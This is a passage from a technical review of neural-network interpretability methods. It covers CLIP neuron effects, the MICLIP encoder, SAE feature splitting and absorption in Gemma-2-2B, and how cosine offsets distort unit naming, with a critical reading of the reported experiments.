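The sums run over all later heads $h$ and all patches $i$, including the class token. The neuron's activation on patch $i$ is $p_i$, and $\alpha_{h,i}$ is the weight with which head $h$ passes that patch to the class token. The neuron writes the vector $w_n$, which head $h$ transforms by a fixed matrix $V_h$. Only the first bracket depends on the image.

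Replacing the second-order effect of every neuron in layer 9 with its average over images reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet to 29.6%. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages left accuracy at 52.3%, because the later layers could then compensate. Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images.

For each neuron, the method takes the direction $r_n$ along which the neuron's largest effects vary most. On average, this direction explained only 48.2% of the variance in the effects, but replacing every effect with a multiple of $r_n$ plus a constant barely changed the model's accuracy. Like a SemanticLens embedding, $r_n$ represents the neuron as a vector in CLIP's space, but it is computed from what the neuron writes.

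To describe a neuron, they approximate $r_n$ as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings:

$$r_n\approx\sum_j\gamma_j\,t_j,$$

where most of the weights $\gamma_j$ are zero. One neuron's top words included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images it affected most showed both cars and boats. A method that returns one word would hide this. Matching the original model's accuracy took about 128 texts per neuron, however, so a short list of words is only a rough summary.

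Gandelsman and colleagues also used these vectors to locate objects in images. Given a class name, they chose the 200 neurons whose directions had the largest absolute dot products with the name's embedding, and averaged those neurons' activation maps to outline the object. This labeled 78.1% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 76.5% for the best earlier method they tested.

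They also used the neurons' mixed meanings to predict CLIP's mistakes. If a neuron links "elephant" to "dog", adding elephants to a picture of a cat may make CLIP choose "dog" over "cat". In their most successful test, on dogs and deer, CLIP misclassified 22.7% of the generated pictures, compared with 3.3% when they chose words only by their similarity to the class names. In four other tests the figure was between 5% and 8%. Most attempts failed, but the descriptions contained information about the model's errors that word similarity alone did not provide.

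A single direction summarizes a unit's total effect much less well. In the same layer of CLIP, one direction explained only 11.0% of the variance in the neurons' total effects. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found a similar problem in Gemma-2 2B. When they removed the same SAE feature in many contexts, the resulting changes in the scores of all possible next tokens rarely shared one direction. Features for facts, such as the country a city belongs to, tended to have effects along a few directions, while features for copying a word from the prompt had scattered effects, which makes sense because the word to copy is different each time.

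### Training an encoder for activations

The second-order method works only for CLIP. Other vision models don't produce vectors in a space shared with text, so they need a learned map into that space. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) showed that a linear map could do this for a vision model's whole representation of an image. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) learned a separate map for each component, such as an attention head. Both papers trained their maps to reproduce CLIP's embedding of the input image.

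MICLIP, Shi and colleagues' method, adds the model's prediction as a second target and applies the map to single units.

1. The model under study processes a batch of $B$ images. For image $x_i$, the program stores the activation vector $a_i$ of one layer and the predicted label $\hat c_i$.
2. A trainable encoder, which is a single matrix $W$, turns the activations into $n_i=Wa_i$.
3. CLIP's text encoder embeds the predicted label as $t_i$, and its image encoder embeds the image as $v_i$. Both encoders are frozen, so only $W$ changes.
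4. Training moves $n_i$ closer to $t_i$ and $v_i$ than to the labels and images of other examples in the batch.

The loss is the sum of two terms with the same form as CLIP's own loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CLIP}}(n,t)+\mathcal L_{\text{CLIP}}(n,v).$$

The first term compares the activations with the predicted labels, and the second compares them with the images. When the model misclassifies an image, the two terms pull the activations in different directions. For example, if the model mistakes a sea anemone for a feather boa, the first term pulls the activations towards the text "feather boa" and the second towards the picture of the anemone.

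Shi and colleagues use this to study mistakes. They encode each layer's activations for a misclassified image and compare them with the correct and predicted labels. In the sea anemone example, the encoded activations were closer to the correct label in some layers, then became closer to "feather boa", which may show where the model went wrong.

Training took 30 minutes for a single pass through 100,000 ImageNet images in batches of 1,024, or about 98 updates. CLIP-Dissect also took 30 minutes to analyse the same images, but it needed 9.7 GB of storage, compared with 94 MB for this method. Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, each image shares its true class with about one other image in its batch on average. The loss counts the other image's identical label as a wrong answer, which limits how low the loss can go but probably does little harm to the names.

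MICLIP learns which activations accompany a prediction, whether or not they cause it. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and the model often predicts "ox" when there is grass in the picture. Training may move the unit towards "ox" even if later layers never use the unit. This correlation is a weaker link to the output than the second-order effect, which follows a path through the network.

### From a whole layer to one unit

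The encoder learns from whole layers, where hundreds of neurons are active at once, but MICLIP then has to embed a single neuron. It does so by encoding a vector that is zero everywhere except at that neuron's position. If $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, the neuron's embedding is $W(a_ie_i)=a_iw_i$, where $a_i$ now stands for the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is column $i$ of $W$. Its score for a concept with text embedding $c$ is

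$$\cos(a_iw_i,c)=\frac{a_i\,w_i\cdot c}{|a_i|\,\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}=\operatorname{sign}(a_i)\cos(w_i,c).$$

Only the sign of the activation affects the score. Activations of 0.1 and 100 give the same score, while -100 reverses its sign. Shi and colleagues state in an appendix that the activation cancels out, but this is true only for positive values, because the denominator contains $|a_i|$. The size of the activation also has no effect only if the encoder has no bias. With a bias $b$, the embedding would be $a_iw_i+b$, so every neuron with a small activation would have an embedding close to $b$.

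The pseudocode for MICLIP sets $a_i=1$ for every neuron, so each neuron has one fixed embedding, the column $w_i$. MICLIP computes the cosine between every column and every concept embedding, and uses the resulting table for both localisation and description.

Because MICLIP fixes the sign, it can miss neurons that represent a concept with a fall in activation. Suppose one neuron rises to 3 on dogs and its column has a cosine of 0.4 with "dog", while another falls to -3 on dogs and its column has a cosine of -0.4. Both push the encoded activations towards "dog", but MICLIP ranks the second near the bottom, even though Shi and colleagues themselves argue that negative activations can support a concept. Taking the absolute value of the cosine, as Gandelsman and colleagues do with their dot products, would find both neurons.

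The cosine also ignores how much a neuron contributes. A neuron with a cosine of 0.6 ranks above one with 0.5, even if $a_iw_i$ typically has a length of 0.01 for the first and 2 for the second. Their contributions in the direction of "dog" would then be 0.006 and 1. A tiny activation gives little reason to think a neuron is important, though a large one does not guarantee a large effect.

In the same appendix, Shi and colleagues consider whether an encoder trained only on full layers can handle a single neuron. The encoder is linear, so a full layer's embedding is the sum of its neurons' embeddings. They conclude that training directly optimises each neuron's embedding, but this doesn't follow when neurons vary together. If two neurons always have the same activation, training depends only on the sum of the encoder's columns for them, $w_1+w_2$. Suppose "dog" points along the first axis,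 with $w_1=(1,3)$ and $w_2=(1,-3)$. The sum, $(2,0)$, has a cosine of 1 with "dog", but each neuron alone has a cosine of only 0.32. The two columns also receive identical updates, so the difference between them stays at its random initial value. Real neurons are rarely exact copies, but the more closely they are correlated, the less the training data determines their separate embeddings.

For an SAE feature, the pseudocode multiplies the feature's direction $d_i$ by its activation $f_i$ on a particular image, adds the SAE's bias vector $b_{\text{pre}}$, and encodes the result. The embedding is $f_iWd_i+Wb_{\text{pre}}$, so its cosine with a concept again depends on the size of the activation. If $Wd_i=(1,0)$ and $Wb_{\text{pre}}=(0,2)$, the cosine with "dog" is 0.45 for an activation of 1 and 0.89 for an activation of 4. All features that are inactive on the image get the same embedding,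 $Wb_{\text{pre}}$. The natural choice, encoding $d_i$ alone to get $Wd_i$, would avoid both problems.

### How much of the perfect score is built in

Shi and colleagues tested descriptions on the last layer of two ImageNet classifiers, where each neuron's correct name is its class. With the 1,000 class names as the concept set, MICLIP named every neuron correctly. CLIP-Dissect correctly named 95.6% of the neurons in ResNet-50 and 95.0% in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

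This perfect score comes almost entirely from how the training data is labeled. In the last layer, the predicted label is by definition the name of the neuron with the highest activation. If "sea lion" were neuron 150, for example, the training data would pair the text "sea lion" with activations in which neuron 150 is highest, and the test would be to name neuron 150. Setting each column of $W$ to the text embedding of the matching class name would give 100% without any information about what the neurons respond to. If someone swapped the names "sea lion" and "truck" in the label list, the output term would learn the swapped names. The test does confirm that the encoder can recover names for single neurons after training on full layers.

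Even the simplest baseline, which ranks neurons by their average activation for each class, was right 99.4% of the time. The harder test repeats Oikarinen and Weng's comparison with lists of common English words. The table shows the average similarity between the chosen word and the class name.

| Concept set | ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect | ResNet-50, MICLIP | ViT-B/16, CLIP-Dissect | ViT-B/16, MICLIP |
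|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 0.416 | 0.433 | 0.272 | 0.431 |
| 10,000 words | 0.470 | 0.503 | 0.364 | 0.475 |
| 20,000 words | 0.526 | 0.581 | 0.438 | 0.578 |

MICLIP scores higher in every case, but it still has the advantage of access to the class names. If a neuron's embedding is close to "sea lion", finding its best common word mostly means finding the common word that CLIP places nearest to "sea lion". That would explain why MICLIP's scores for the two networks are so similar, while CLIP-Dissect's differ by about 0.1. A useful control would be to embed the class names directly and look up the nearest common words, without using the network.

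### Doubling and zeroing five units

Hidden layers are a fairer test because their units have no predefined names. For each ImageNet class, Shi and colleagues found the five best-matching units in one late layer, doubled or zeroed their activations, and measured the change in accuracy. If the units support the class, doubling should raise accuracy and zeroing should lower it. They tested ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and CLIP, whose original accuracies were 80.1%, 80.3% and 61.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points. "Average activation" again means ranking units by their mean activation on images of the class.

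| Units and method | ResNet-50, doubled | ResNet-50, zeroed | ViT-B/16, doubled | ViT-B/16, zeroed | CLIP, doubled | CLIP, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons: average activation | 2.27 | -8.98 | -0.19 | -1.43 | -8.05 | -23.30 |
| Neurons: Network Dissection | 0.78 | -2.95 | 0.35 | -0.37 | 0.23 | -0.88 |
| Neurons: CLIP-Dissect | 3.05 | -12.31 | 0.19 | -0.04 | -0.04 | -1.16 |
| Neurons: MICLIP | 5.32 | -17.24 | 0.18 | -0.04 | 1.10 | -1.50 |
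| SAE features: average activation | 4.34 | -11.98 | 3.68 | -22.77 | 0.43 | -15.94 |
| SAE features: Network Dissection | 0.02 | -0.08 | 1.12 | -4.03 | 0.50 | -1.99 |
| SAE features: CLIP-Dissect | 2.27 | -7.30 | 5.04 | -27.78 | 4.85 | -11.05 |
| SAE features: MICLIP | 3.89 | -10.99 | 5.57 | -32.04 | 5.88 | -17.70 |

MICLIP has the largest change in the expected direction in seven of the twelve comparisons. Its best results are on ResNet-50 neurons and on the SAE features of the two transformers. On ResNet-50 SAE features, ranking by average activation beats it for both doubling and zeroing. This somewhat weakens the argument against relying on activations, since the baseline uses only their size.

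On ViT-B/16 neurons, MICLIP has almost no effect. Zeroing the five neurons it selects lowers accuracy by 0.04 points, or about 20 images in 50,000. Five neurons are a tiny part of the layer, and the model probably spreads each class over many more. The fixed sign may also contribute, because activations in a transformer's running vectors can be negative, but ResNet-50's activations at this point in the network cannot. If MICLIP matches a neuron to a class and the neuron's activation is negative on images of that class, doubling it would push the encoded activations away from the class.

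The choice of unit matters much more here than the choice of method. In ViT-B/16, zeroing five SAE features instead of five neurons lowers accuracy by 32.04 points with MICLIP and 27.78 with CLIP-Dissect. The SAE's imperfect reconstruction of the layer could explain some of the drop but is unlikely to explain most of it, because the same procedure lowers accuracy by only 4.03 points with the features chosen by Network Dissection.

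Ranking CLIP's neurons by average activation and zeroing the top ones lowers accuracy by 23.30 points, by far the most of any method, but doubling the same neurons also lowers it, by 8.05 points. These neurons probably have large activations on most images and matter for every class. The zeroing result alone would therefore be misleading, so using both edits is a strength of the experiment. Testing each edit on other classes too, as Melander and colleagues did, would help show whether doubling makes the model better at recognising the class or only more likely to predict it.

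Shi and colleagues also tried the method on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. LLaVA had to choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels and was right for only 11.78% of images. Doubling MICLIP's features in its image encoder raised accuracy by 1.11 percentage points, and zeroing them lowered it by 1.87. Doing the same to CLIP-Dissect's features made almost no difference.

### What each half of the loss adds

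Shi and colleagues compared the two terms of the loss by training one encoder on input images only and another on predicted labels only. They repeated the ImageNet interventions and tested CLIP on a dataset of textures, such as "striped", which were not among the training labels. The table shows the changes for SAE features.

| Training target | ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, doubled | ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, zeroed | CLIP on textures, doubled | CLIP on textures, zeroed |
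|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 4.47 | -24.29 | 2.84 | -6.85 |
| Labels only | 5.69 | -32.79 | 1.15 | -2.96 |
| Both | 5.57 | -32.04 | 2.00 | -4.98 |

The combination looks more like a compromise than the synergy Shi and colleagues describe. Labels alone gave the best result in all eight comparisons on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, counting both neurons and features. Images alone gave the best result in all four comparisons on textures. The full method was best in three of the sixteen comparisons, all with CLIP on ImageNet. On textures, the full method was about level with CLIP-Dissect when SAE features were zeroed (-4.98 against -5.04).

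The training targets probably explain this pattern. The labels provide at most 1,000 different vectors, nearly all of them for object names, so training on them does little to make an encoder preserve information about stripes. The images provide 100,000 vectors, and CLIP's embedding of a zebra image carries some information about stripes as well as animals. On this evidence, training on labels alone is better for editing how a classifier handles its own classes. For concepts outside the label list, the best variant uses no information about the output. This may be due more to the limits of class labels than to outputs in general, because a label keeps only the model's top choice and discards the rest of its response to the image.

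## Why the two directions can disagree

Most of the methods so far use one table of scores both to find the best unit for a concept and to name the concept a unit represents. The best unit for "dog" can therefore be named "fur" if it scores even higher for "fur". Zhang and colleagues argue that a better score would not fix this, because a concept may need several units and a unit may help represent several concepts.

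Evidence for this view predates SAEs. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argued in *Net2Vec* that an image classifier may need far more concepts than a layer has channels, so it must represent at least some of them with combinations of channels. For each concept in Broden, they trained a weighted combination of AlexNet's channels to recognise it, and compared the result with the best single channel. The combinations did better on average, and up to four times as well for some colours. In the last convolutional layer, accuracy levelled off at around 15 of the 256 channels for scenes and by 50 for most kinds of concept. Some of those channels may help only because they correlate with the concept, so these numbers probably overstate how many channels represent it.

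### Three ways to match a concept

Zhang and colleagues define a unit, like a concept, as a set of inputs, namely those on which its activation is above zero. A group of units also has a set, which contains the inputs that activate every unit in the group. If $N_i$ is the set for unit $i$, the set for a group $M$ is

$$\theta_M=\bigcap_{i\in M}N_i .$$

They distinguish three increasingly strict ways in which a group can match a concept $C$.

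- *Detection* requires the group to be active on all of $C$, apart from inputs with zero probability. It may be active on other inputs too.
- *Separation* requires the group to be active on all of $C$ and on nothing else in the data.
- *Approximation* also counts points in activation space where there are no data, and allows a total error of at most $\varepsilon$.

If 100 of 1,000 photographs show dogs, a unit that is active on all 1,000 detects dogs, but it also detects cats and cars. A more selective unit might be active on 120 photographs, 80 of which show dogs. It misses 20 dog photographs and wrongly includes 40 others, so its separation error is 60/1,000, or 6%, and its F1 is 160/220, or 0.73. Even a unit that separates dogs from everything else in these photographs could still be active on an unfamiliar input, such as an X-ray.

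These sets don't record how strongly a unit activates. A unit with an activation of 100 on tigers and 0.01 on cars has the same set as a unit that responds equally to both, so the set-based account can make a unit look more polysemantic than it is in practice.

### When one unit is enough

In a ReLU SAE, the standard kind that sets negative values to zero, a unit is active when a weighted sum of the layer's activations exceeds a threshold. If the layer had only two neurons, we could plot each input as a point, and a straight line would separate the inputs that activate the unit from those that don't.

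If the dogs are all in one corner of the sheet, a single line can cut off that corner, so one unit can separate them from the other inputs. If the dogs are in the middle, with cats, horses and cars all around them, any line that keeps the dogs together leaves some other inputs on their side, but three lines can form a triangle around the dogs. Each of the three units is active on the dogs and many other inputs, and only the dogs activate all three. If the dogs form a ring around the cats, no number of lines will work, because any group of units that is active on the whole ring is also active on the cats inside it.

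The general conditions use the convex hull of a set, $\operatorname{Conv}(C)$. On paper, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the dots. Let $D$ be all the data outside $C$. One unit can separate $C$ if and only if

$$\operatorname{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{\operatorname{Conv}(D)}=\varnothing,$$

and a finite group of units can separate it if and only if

$$\operatorname{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{D}=\varnothing .$$

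The bar adds points that the set approaches without reaching, which makes no difference for a finite dataset. One unit can therefore represent a concept only if the rubber band around the concept's data doesn't touch the one around the rest of the data, while a group of units only needs the concept's rubber band to contain no other data.

A unit active at two points is also active everywhere between them, since its score there is a weighted average of two positive numbers. Any group of units that covers $C$ must therefore cover the whole convex hull of $C$. If a point lies outside the hull, some line separates it from the hull, so a unit can be active on all of $C$ but not at that point. Zhang and colleagues prove that finitely many such units can exclude all the other data, provided none of it lies in the hull. Some hierarchies fail this condition. For example, if dogs lie in the middle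 of the animals, "animals other than dogs" forms a ring whose hull contains the dogs, so any group of units that covers the other animals also covers dogs.

A precise group can therefore contain polysemantic units. With 100 units, there are 166,750 groups of up to three, although many may have the same set or an empty one. Fitting a concept's outline closely can still take many units. Zhang and colleagues show that, for a smooth convex region in $r$ dimensions, the extra error from using $m$ flat boundaries is at most proportional to $m^{-2/(r-1)}$. Doubling the number of units cuts this bound by 75% in two dimensions, but by only about 8% in 17.

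The theorems do not apply to Top-K SAEs, where a unit is active only if it is also among the $K$ highest-scoring units. Suppose $K=2$ and three units have scores of $1$, $x+2$ and $-x+2$. The first unit is active at $x=-2$ and at $x=2$. At $x=0$ it is inactive because the other two both score 2, so the set of inputs that activate it has a gap in the middle.

The theorems also describe what suitable units could do, but training may not find them. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on eight separate clusters of points in a plane and treated each cluster as a concept. For a cluster surrounded by others, the F1 in a ReLU SAE rose from 0.405 with one unit to 0.887 with seven. For a cluster on the edge, one unit could have been enough, and in some SAEs it was. In another SAE, the best single unit reached only 0.475, while three units together reached 0.996.

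They repeated the test with ten classes of photographs and with sentences from reviews, grouped by star rating from one to five. In ReLU SAEs, 13 of these 15 concepts scored best with more than one unit. But when they included Top-K SAEs, 12 of the 15 scored best with a single Top-K unit. So the number of units a concept needs depends on the type of SAE as well as on the concept.

### Two maps that are not inverses

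Zhang and colleagues describe the two directions with two maps. For a set of inputs $A$, the first map returns every unit that is active on all of $A$. For a group of units $M$, the second returns every input that activates all of $M$:

$$f(A)=\{i: A\subseteq N_i\},\qquad g(M)=\bigcap_{i\in M}N_i .$$

In their example, the units for "tiger" are 1, 2 and 4, but unit 4 is also active on cars. The other details in the table are invented.

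| | Tigers | Zebras | Lions | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | active | active | | |
| Unit 2 | active | | active | |
| Unit 3 | | | | active |
| Unit 4 | active | | | active |

We can now make a round trip, from inputs to units and back to inputs.

| Starting inputs | Units active on all of them | Inputs that activate all those units |
|---|---|---|
| Tigers | 1, 2, 4 | tigers |
| Cars | 3, 4 | cars |
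| Zebras | 1 | tigers and zebras |
| Lions | 2 | tigers and lions |
| Zebras and cars | none | everything |

Going from tigers to their units and back gives only tigers, even though none of the three units is specific to tigers. Doing the same for zebras gives both zebras and tigers, because no unit is active for zebras but not for tigers. The last row follows from the convention that an empty group of units is active on every input.

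The two maps form what mathematicians call a Galois connection:

$$A\subseteq g(M)\iff M\subseteq f(A).$$

The left side means that every input in $A$ activates every unit in $M$. This is equivalent to the right side, which means that every unit in $M$ is active on every input in $A$.

If we set $M=f(A)$, the right side is true, so $A\subseteq g(f(A))$. A round trip can therefore add inputs but never remove any. A second round trip adds no inputs. Every unit in $f(A)$ is active on all of the enlarged set, and enlarging a set cannot give its inputs more units in common, so the group of shared units stays the same.

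The maps are exact, but most methods return only one unit or one name, which creates further disagreements. Suppose the data contain 100 tigers and 300 cars, and a small SAE has only unit 4. The unit's F1 is 0.40 for "tiger" and 0.86 for "car". A search for tigers returns unit 4 because it is the only unit, but a search for the unit's name returns "car", the name with the higher F1.

### Predicting which names will be wrong

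Zhang and colleagues looked for such disagreements in SAEs trained on twelve partly overlapping clusters in a plane. For each cluster $C$, they computed the round trip $g(f(C))$. They call $C$ a parent if the result contains another whole cluster, and a child if $C$ lies inside another cluster's result and its own result contains no other cluster. Separately, they chose the group of units with the best F1 for $C$, then named that group after the concept it matched best.

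For parents, the best available group was named after a different concept 83% of the time in ReLU SAEs and 80% in Top-K SAEs. For children, the figures were 2.5% and 4.8%. For example, suppose two clusters have 100 points each, and the best available group for the first cluster is active on 80 points in that cluster and all 100 in the second. The group's F1 is 0.57 for the first cluster and 0.71 for the second, so it gets the second cluster's name.

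Some of this contrast follows from the definition, because a region that contains all of another cluster is likely to match that cluster well. More usefully, the round trip often predicts which wrong name results. In 70 to 74% of the disagreements, the name was the cluster with the largest share of its points inside $g(f(C))$.

"Parent" and "child" describe only geometry here, because none of the clusters is a subcategory of another. The regions of clusters near the centre covered 92 to 95% of their outer neighbours, while the outer clusters' regions covered 70 to 73% of the inner ones. A researcher who saw only the units might mistake this asymmetry for a hierarchy of meanings.

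### Round trips in a language model

Zhang and colleagues ran a test on real activations using 36 published SAEs of Gemma-2-2B, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features each. The inputs were 168,964 tokens from the model's vocabulary, and the first concepts were the 26 letters a token can start with. A classifier trained on the whole layer identified the first letter 95.8% of the time, so the layer contains the information.

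The exact maps are too strict for such data, because a unit that misses one token in thousands no longer counts. Zhang and colleagues therefore let a unit count if it is active on at least 70% of the concept. But requiring all such units to be active at once can exclude much of the concept. Suppose a concept has five inputs, and unit A is active on all five, unit B on the first four and unit C on the last four. All three units pass, but only three of the five inputs activate all of them. To avoid this, they chose the single passing unit that was active on the fewest tokens.

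Only 5% of the letters' units matched their letters, meaning that at least 70% of the tokens the unit was active on also started with the letter. Choosing the unit with the best F1 instead gave the same figure. In 55% of cases, the unit covered the letter but was also active on many other tokens. These units were typically active on 97% of the letter's tokens, but on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. For example, the unit for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second position, so "the letter near the start" describes these units better, though still roughly.

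The researchers then tested 1,628 concepts, including letters, longer beginnings such as "st" and "str", and lists of words such as weekdays. They went from each concept to its unit, and from the unit back to the smallest concept that contained at least 70% of the unit's tokens. This led back to the original concept in only 0.3% of cases. It led to a broader concept in another 37.5%, and never to a narrower one.

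The 0.3% is probably low partly because about two thirds of the concepts are three-letter beginnings. These typically cover 76 tokens each, and a language model is unlikely to represent every one of them separately. Letters returned in 6% of cases overall, and in about half of cases in the sparser Top-K SAEs with 4,000 features.

The results for nested concepts are harder to explain away. Every token that starts with "tw" also starts with "t", but in one SAE the unit chosen for "tw" was the unit for "w", and only 6% of the tokens that activated it also activated the unit for "t". Across 58,104 nested pairs of concepts, only 0.8% had two units nested in the same order. In 39% both concepts shared a unit, and in 29% neither unit contained the other. This last outcome occurred for 27% of the two-letter beginnings but only 1.4% of random sets of the same size, so small set size alone doesn't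 explain it.

Starting from the units gave more orderly results. Zhang and colleagues paired each unit with the smallest broader unit that contained it, and had a language model describe both. When the broader unit was active on less than 1% of tokens, 70% of the pairs were real hierarchies of meaning, such as units for Reuters and CNN inside a unit for news media. But for 87% of the contained units, the broader unit was active on more than 10% of tokens, and only 3% of those pairs were real hierarchies. The comparison between the two directions is also uneven, because a language model can describe almost any set of tokens, while a search can return only existing units.

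All of these tests used isolated tokens, so they cover only spelling and the meanings of single words. They could not reveal a unit for sarcasm, for example.

### Feature splitting

*Feature splitting* occurs when one unit in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower units in a larger one. The broad unit's set is roughly the union of the narrower units' sets, which overlap very little. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger SAE, this feature became three, for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

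The two exact maps handle splitting poorly. If no unit is active on all base64 text, $f$ returns the empty group, and mapping that group back returns every input. The three units still cover the concept as a union, because at least one of them is active on any base64 text. But Zhang and colleagues define groups as intersections, which require every unit in the group to be active.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) detect splits by adding units to a sparse probe one at a time. If an extra unit raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. In one SAE of Gemma-2-2B, they found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Both have accurate names, but a search for "starts with L" that returns only one of them misses the other's tokens. Chanin and colleagues do not think such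 a split is necessarily a problem, since both features are easy to identify and some users may prefer the finer distinction.

Splitting does not always require more features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports an SAE that spread one yes-or-no attribute over many features, even though it could have used them for other attributes. Splitting can also lower the training loss. In a toy model with data from two clusters, an SAE with enough suitably randomised features had a lower loss than the seemingly ideal SAE with one feature per cluster.

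*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* found that larger SAEs can combine several features from a smaller SAE into one feature, as well as divide features.

### Feature absorption

Splitting leaves a concept with several accurate units. Chanin and colleagues named another problem, *feature absorption*, in which a unit looks accurate for a concept but has unexpected gaps. In one SAE of Gemma-2-2B, a feature detected tokens that start with "s" with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most such tokens but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead.

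This lowers the training loss. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length one at right angles, and the token "short" is represented by their sum. An SAE with a feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, so its sparsity penalty is proportional to 2. An SAE whose "short" feature points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the token equally well with one activation of $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41), so its penalty is lower and its "starts with S" feature stays inactive.

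Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second occurred only with the first, the SAE's feature for the first was inactive whenever the second was present.

They also checked that the "short" feature had taken over part of the other feature's role. Gemma had to give the first letter of each token, and for the token "short", the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they removed the feature's component in the "starts with S" direction, the effect disappeared.

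With absorption, the two directions can agree and still mislead. A search for "starts with S" finds the main feature, and the feature's top examples support the same name. But switching that feature off leaves in place the model's information that "short" starts with S.

Zhang and colleagues question the usual explanation that a narrow concept absorbs the broad one that contains it. They examined 7,067 absorbing units in the Gemma SAEs, and none was contained in the unit it replaced. About half of the tokens they responded to did not start with the relevant letter. In one SAE, the unit for "s" missed 682 tokens, and a single unit that responded to "st" anywhere, including in "estanding" and "RestController", absorbed 306 of them. The two units overlap on tokens that start with "st", and the SAE uses the more specific unit for those tokens.

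Allowing more active features reduces absorption but can make units highly polysemantic. In Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 features, Zhang and colleagues found that when $K$, the number of active features, was 40, a narrower unit was active and the letter's main units were not on 35% of the letter's tokens. This fell to 4% when $K$ was 160, and to almost zero when it was 640. But at 640, a letter's main unit was active on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters.

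### Whether larger SAEs restore the match

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that a model's representations are sums of a few "atomic" features from a large fixed set. They prove that, under some further conditions, SAEs of increasing size recover more and more of the most common atomic features, if the number of active features is suitable. On this theory, splitting that appears at one SAE size can disappear at a larger size.

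They illustrate this with pets. An SAE with only one feature available for pets learns one that is active on all of them. With two, it learns one for dogs and one for cats, each mixed with the direction for pets, and no feature covers all pets. With three, it can learn separate features for pets, dogs and cats.

In this last case, the round trips work. The units for dogs are "pet" and "dog", and only dogs activate both. The unit for pets is "pet", and all pets activate it. The relation is still many-to-many, because dogs have two units and the "pet" unit covers both dogs and cats. A concept can therefore return to itself even when the matches are many-to-many. The round trip fails when the SAE lacks the units needed to distinguish the concept from others.

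Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two models that turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE. They also tracked a feature for words that start with "a" across SAEs. It was active on 96% of the words that start with "ab" in the smallest SAE, 24% in an SAE with 2,048 features, and 95% in the largest. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many features per input as the largest ones, so too strict a limit on active features may have been the main cause.

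This is good evidence that larger SAEs can recover broad features that smaller ones lose, but weaker evidence that those features are the concepts people have in mind. For example, a feature for "b near the start" could appear in SAEs of every size and still not match "starts with b". The experiments also used vectors for whole texts, and Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on the internal layers of a language model.

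### What a best match is good for

A unit can be useful without matching a concept exactly. A letter unit in Gemma that covers nearly all of its letter's tokens is good enough for making a shortlist, because someone can discard the wrong tokens afterward. But it is a poor choice for removing the letter from the model, because most of the tokens affected would not belong to that letter.

Groups of units can also help recognise concepts that have no unit of their own. Zhang and colleagues trained Top-K SAEs on photographs that excluded one class, tench, a kind of fish. The best combination of units still recognised tench with an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a single unit when the training data included tench.

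In their earlier position paper on SAEs, Peng and colleagues describe a comparison of classifiers for known concepts on 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers trained on SAE features did not outperform those trained on the model's own activations. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the information an SAE loses when it reconstructs the activations.

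## Whether closeness in the embedding space means the same concept

SemanticLens and MICLIP find and name units by measuring how close a unit's vector is to a text's vector in CLIP's space, and CLIP-Dissect relies on the same kind of closeness between images and words. All three assume that a high cosine indicates a shared concept. But a cosine can also be high because one vector is fairly close to everything, because of how a query is worded, or because a word has a second meaning. Some of these problems affect only naming, and others only search.

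### Offsets in the table of scores

To see how a vector can score highly with everything, scale all unit vectors and text vectors to length one, so that their inner product is the cosine. Let $m$ be the average unit vector and $n$ the average text vector. We can then write unit $u$ as $m+x_u$ and concept $c$ as $n+y_c$, and their cosine is

$$(m+x_u)\cdot(n+y_c)=m\cdot n+x_u\cdot n+m\cdot y_c+x_u\cdot y_c .$$

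Only the last term depends on how this unit relates to this concept. The first is the same for the whole table. The second adds a constant to the unit's row, and this constant is large if the unit's vector points towards texts in general. The third adds a constant to the concept's column, and this constant is large if the text's vector points towards units in general.

Such constants are called offsets. If $\alpha_u$ is the offset of a unit and $\beta_c$ that of a concept, the score becomes $s(u,c)+\alpha_u+\beta_c$. When we name a unit, $\alpha_u$ is the same for every candidate, so it drops out:

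$$\arg\max_c\,[s(u,c)+\alpha_u+\beta_c]=\arg\max_c\,[s(u,c)+\beta_c].$$

When we search for a concept, $\beta_c$ drops out instead:

$$\arg\max_u\,[s(u,c)+\alpha_u+\beta_c]=\arg\max_u\,[s(u,c)+\alpha_u].$$

In the example with three units, unit 1 scored 0.31 for "dog" and 0.34 for "fur", and unit 2 scored 0.27 for "dog" and 0.22 for "fur". Subtracting 0.05 from every "fur" score changes unit 1's name from "fur" to "dog", but unit 1 still ranks first for "fur". Subtracting 0.06 from all of unit 1's scores leaves its name as "fur", but unit 2 now ranks first for "dog", with 0.27 to unit 1's 0.25.

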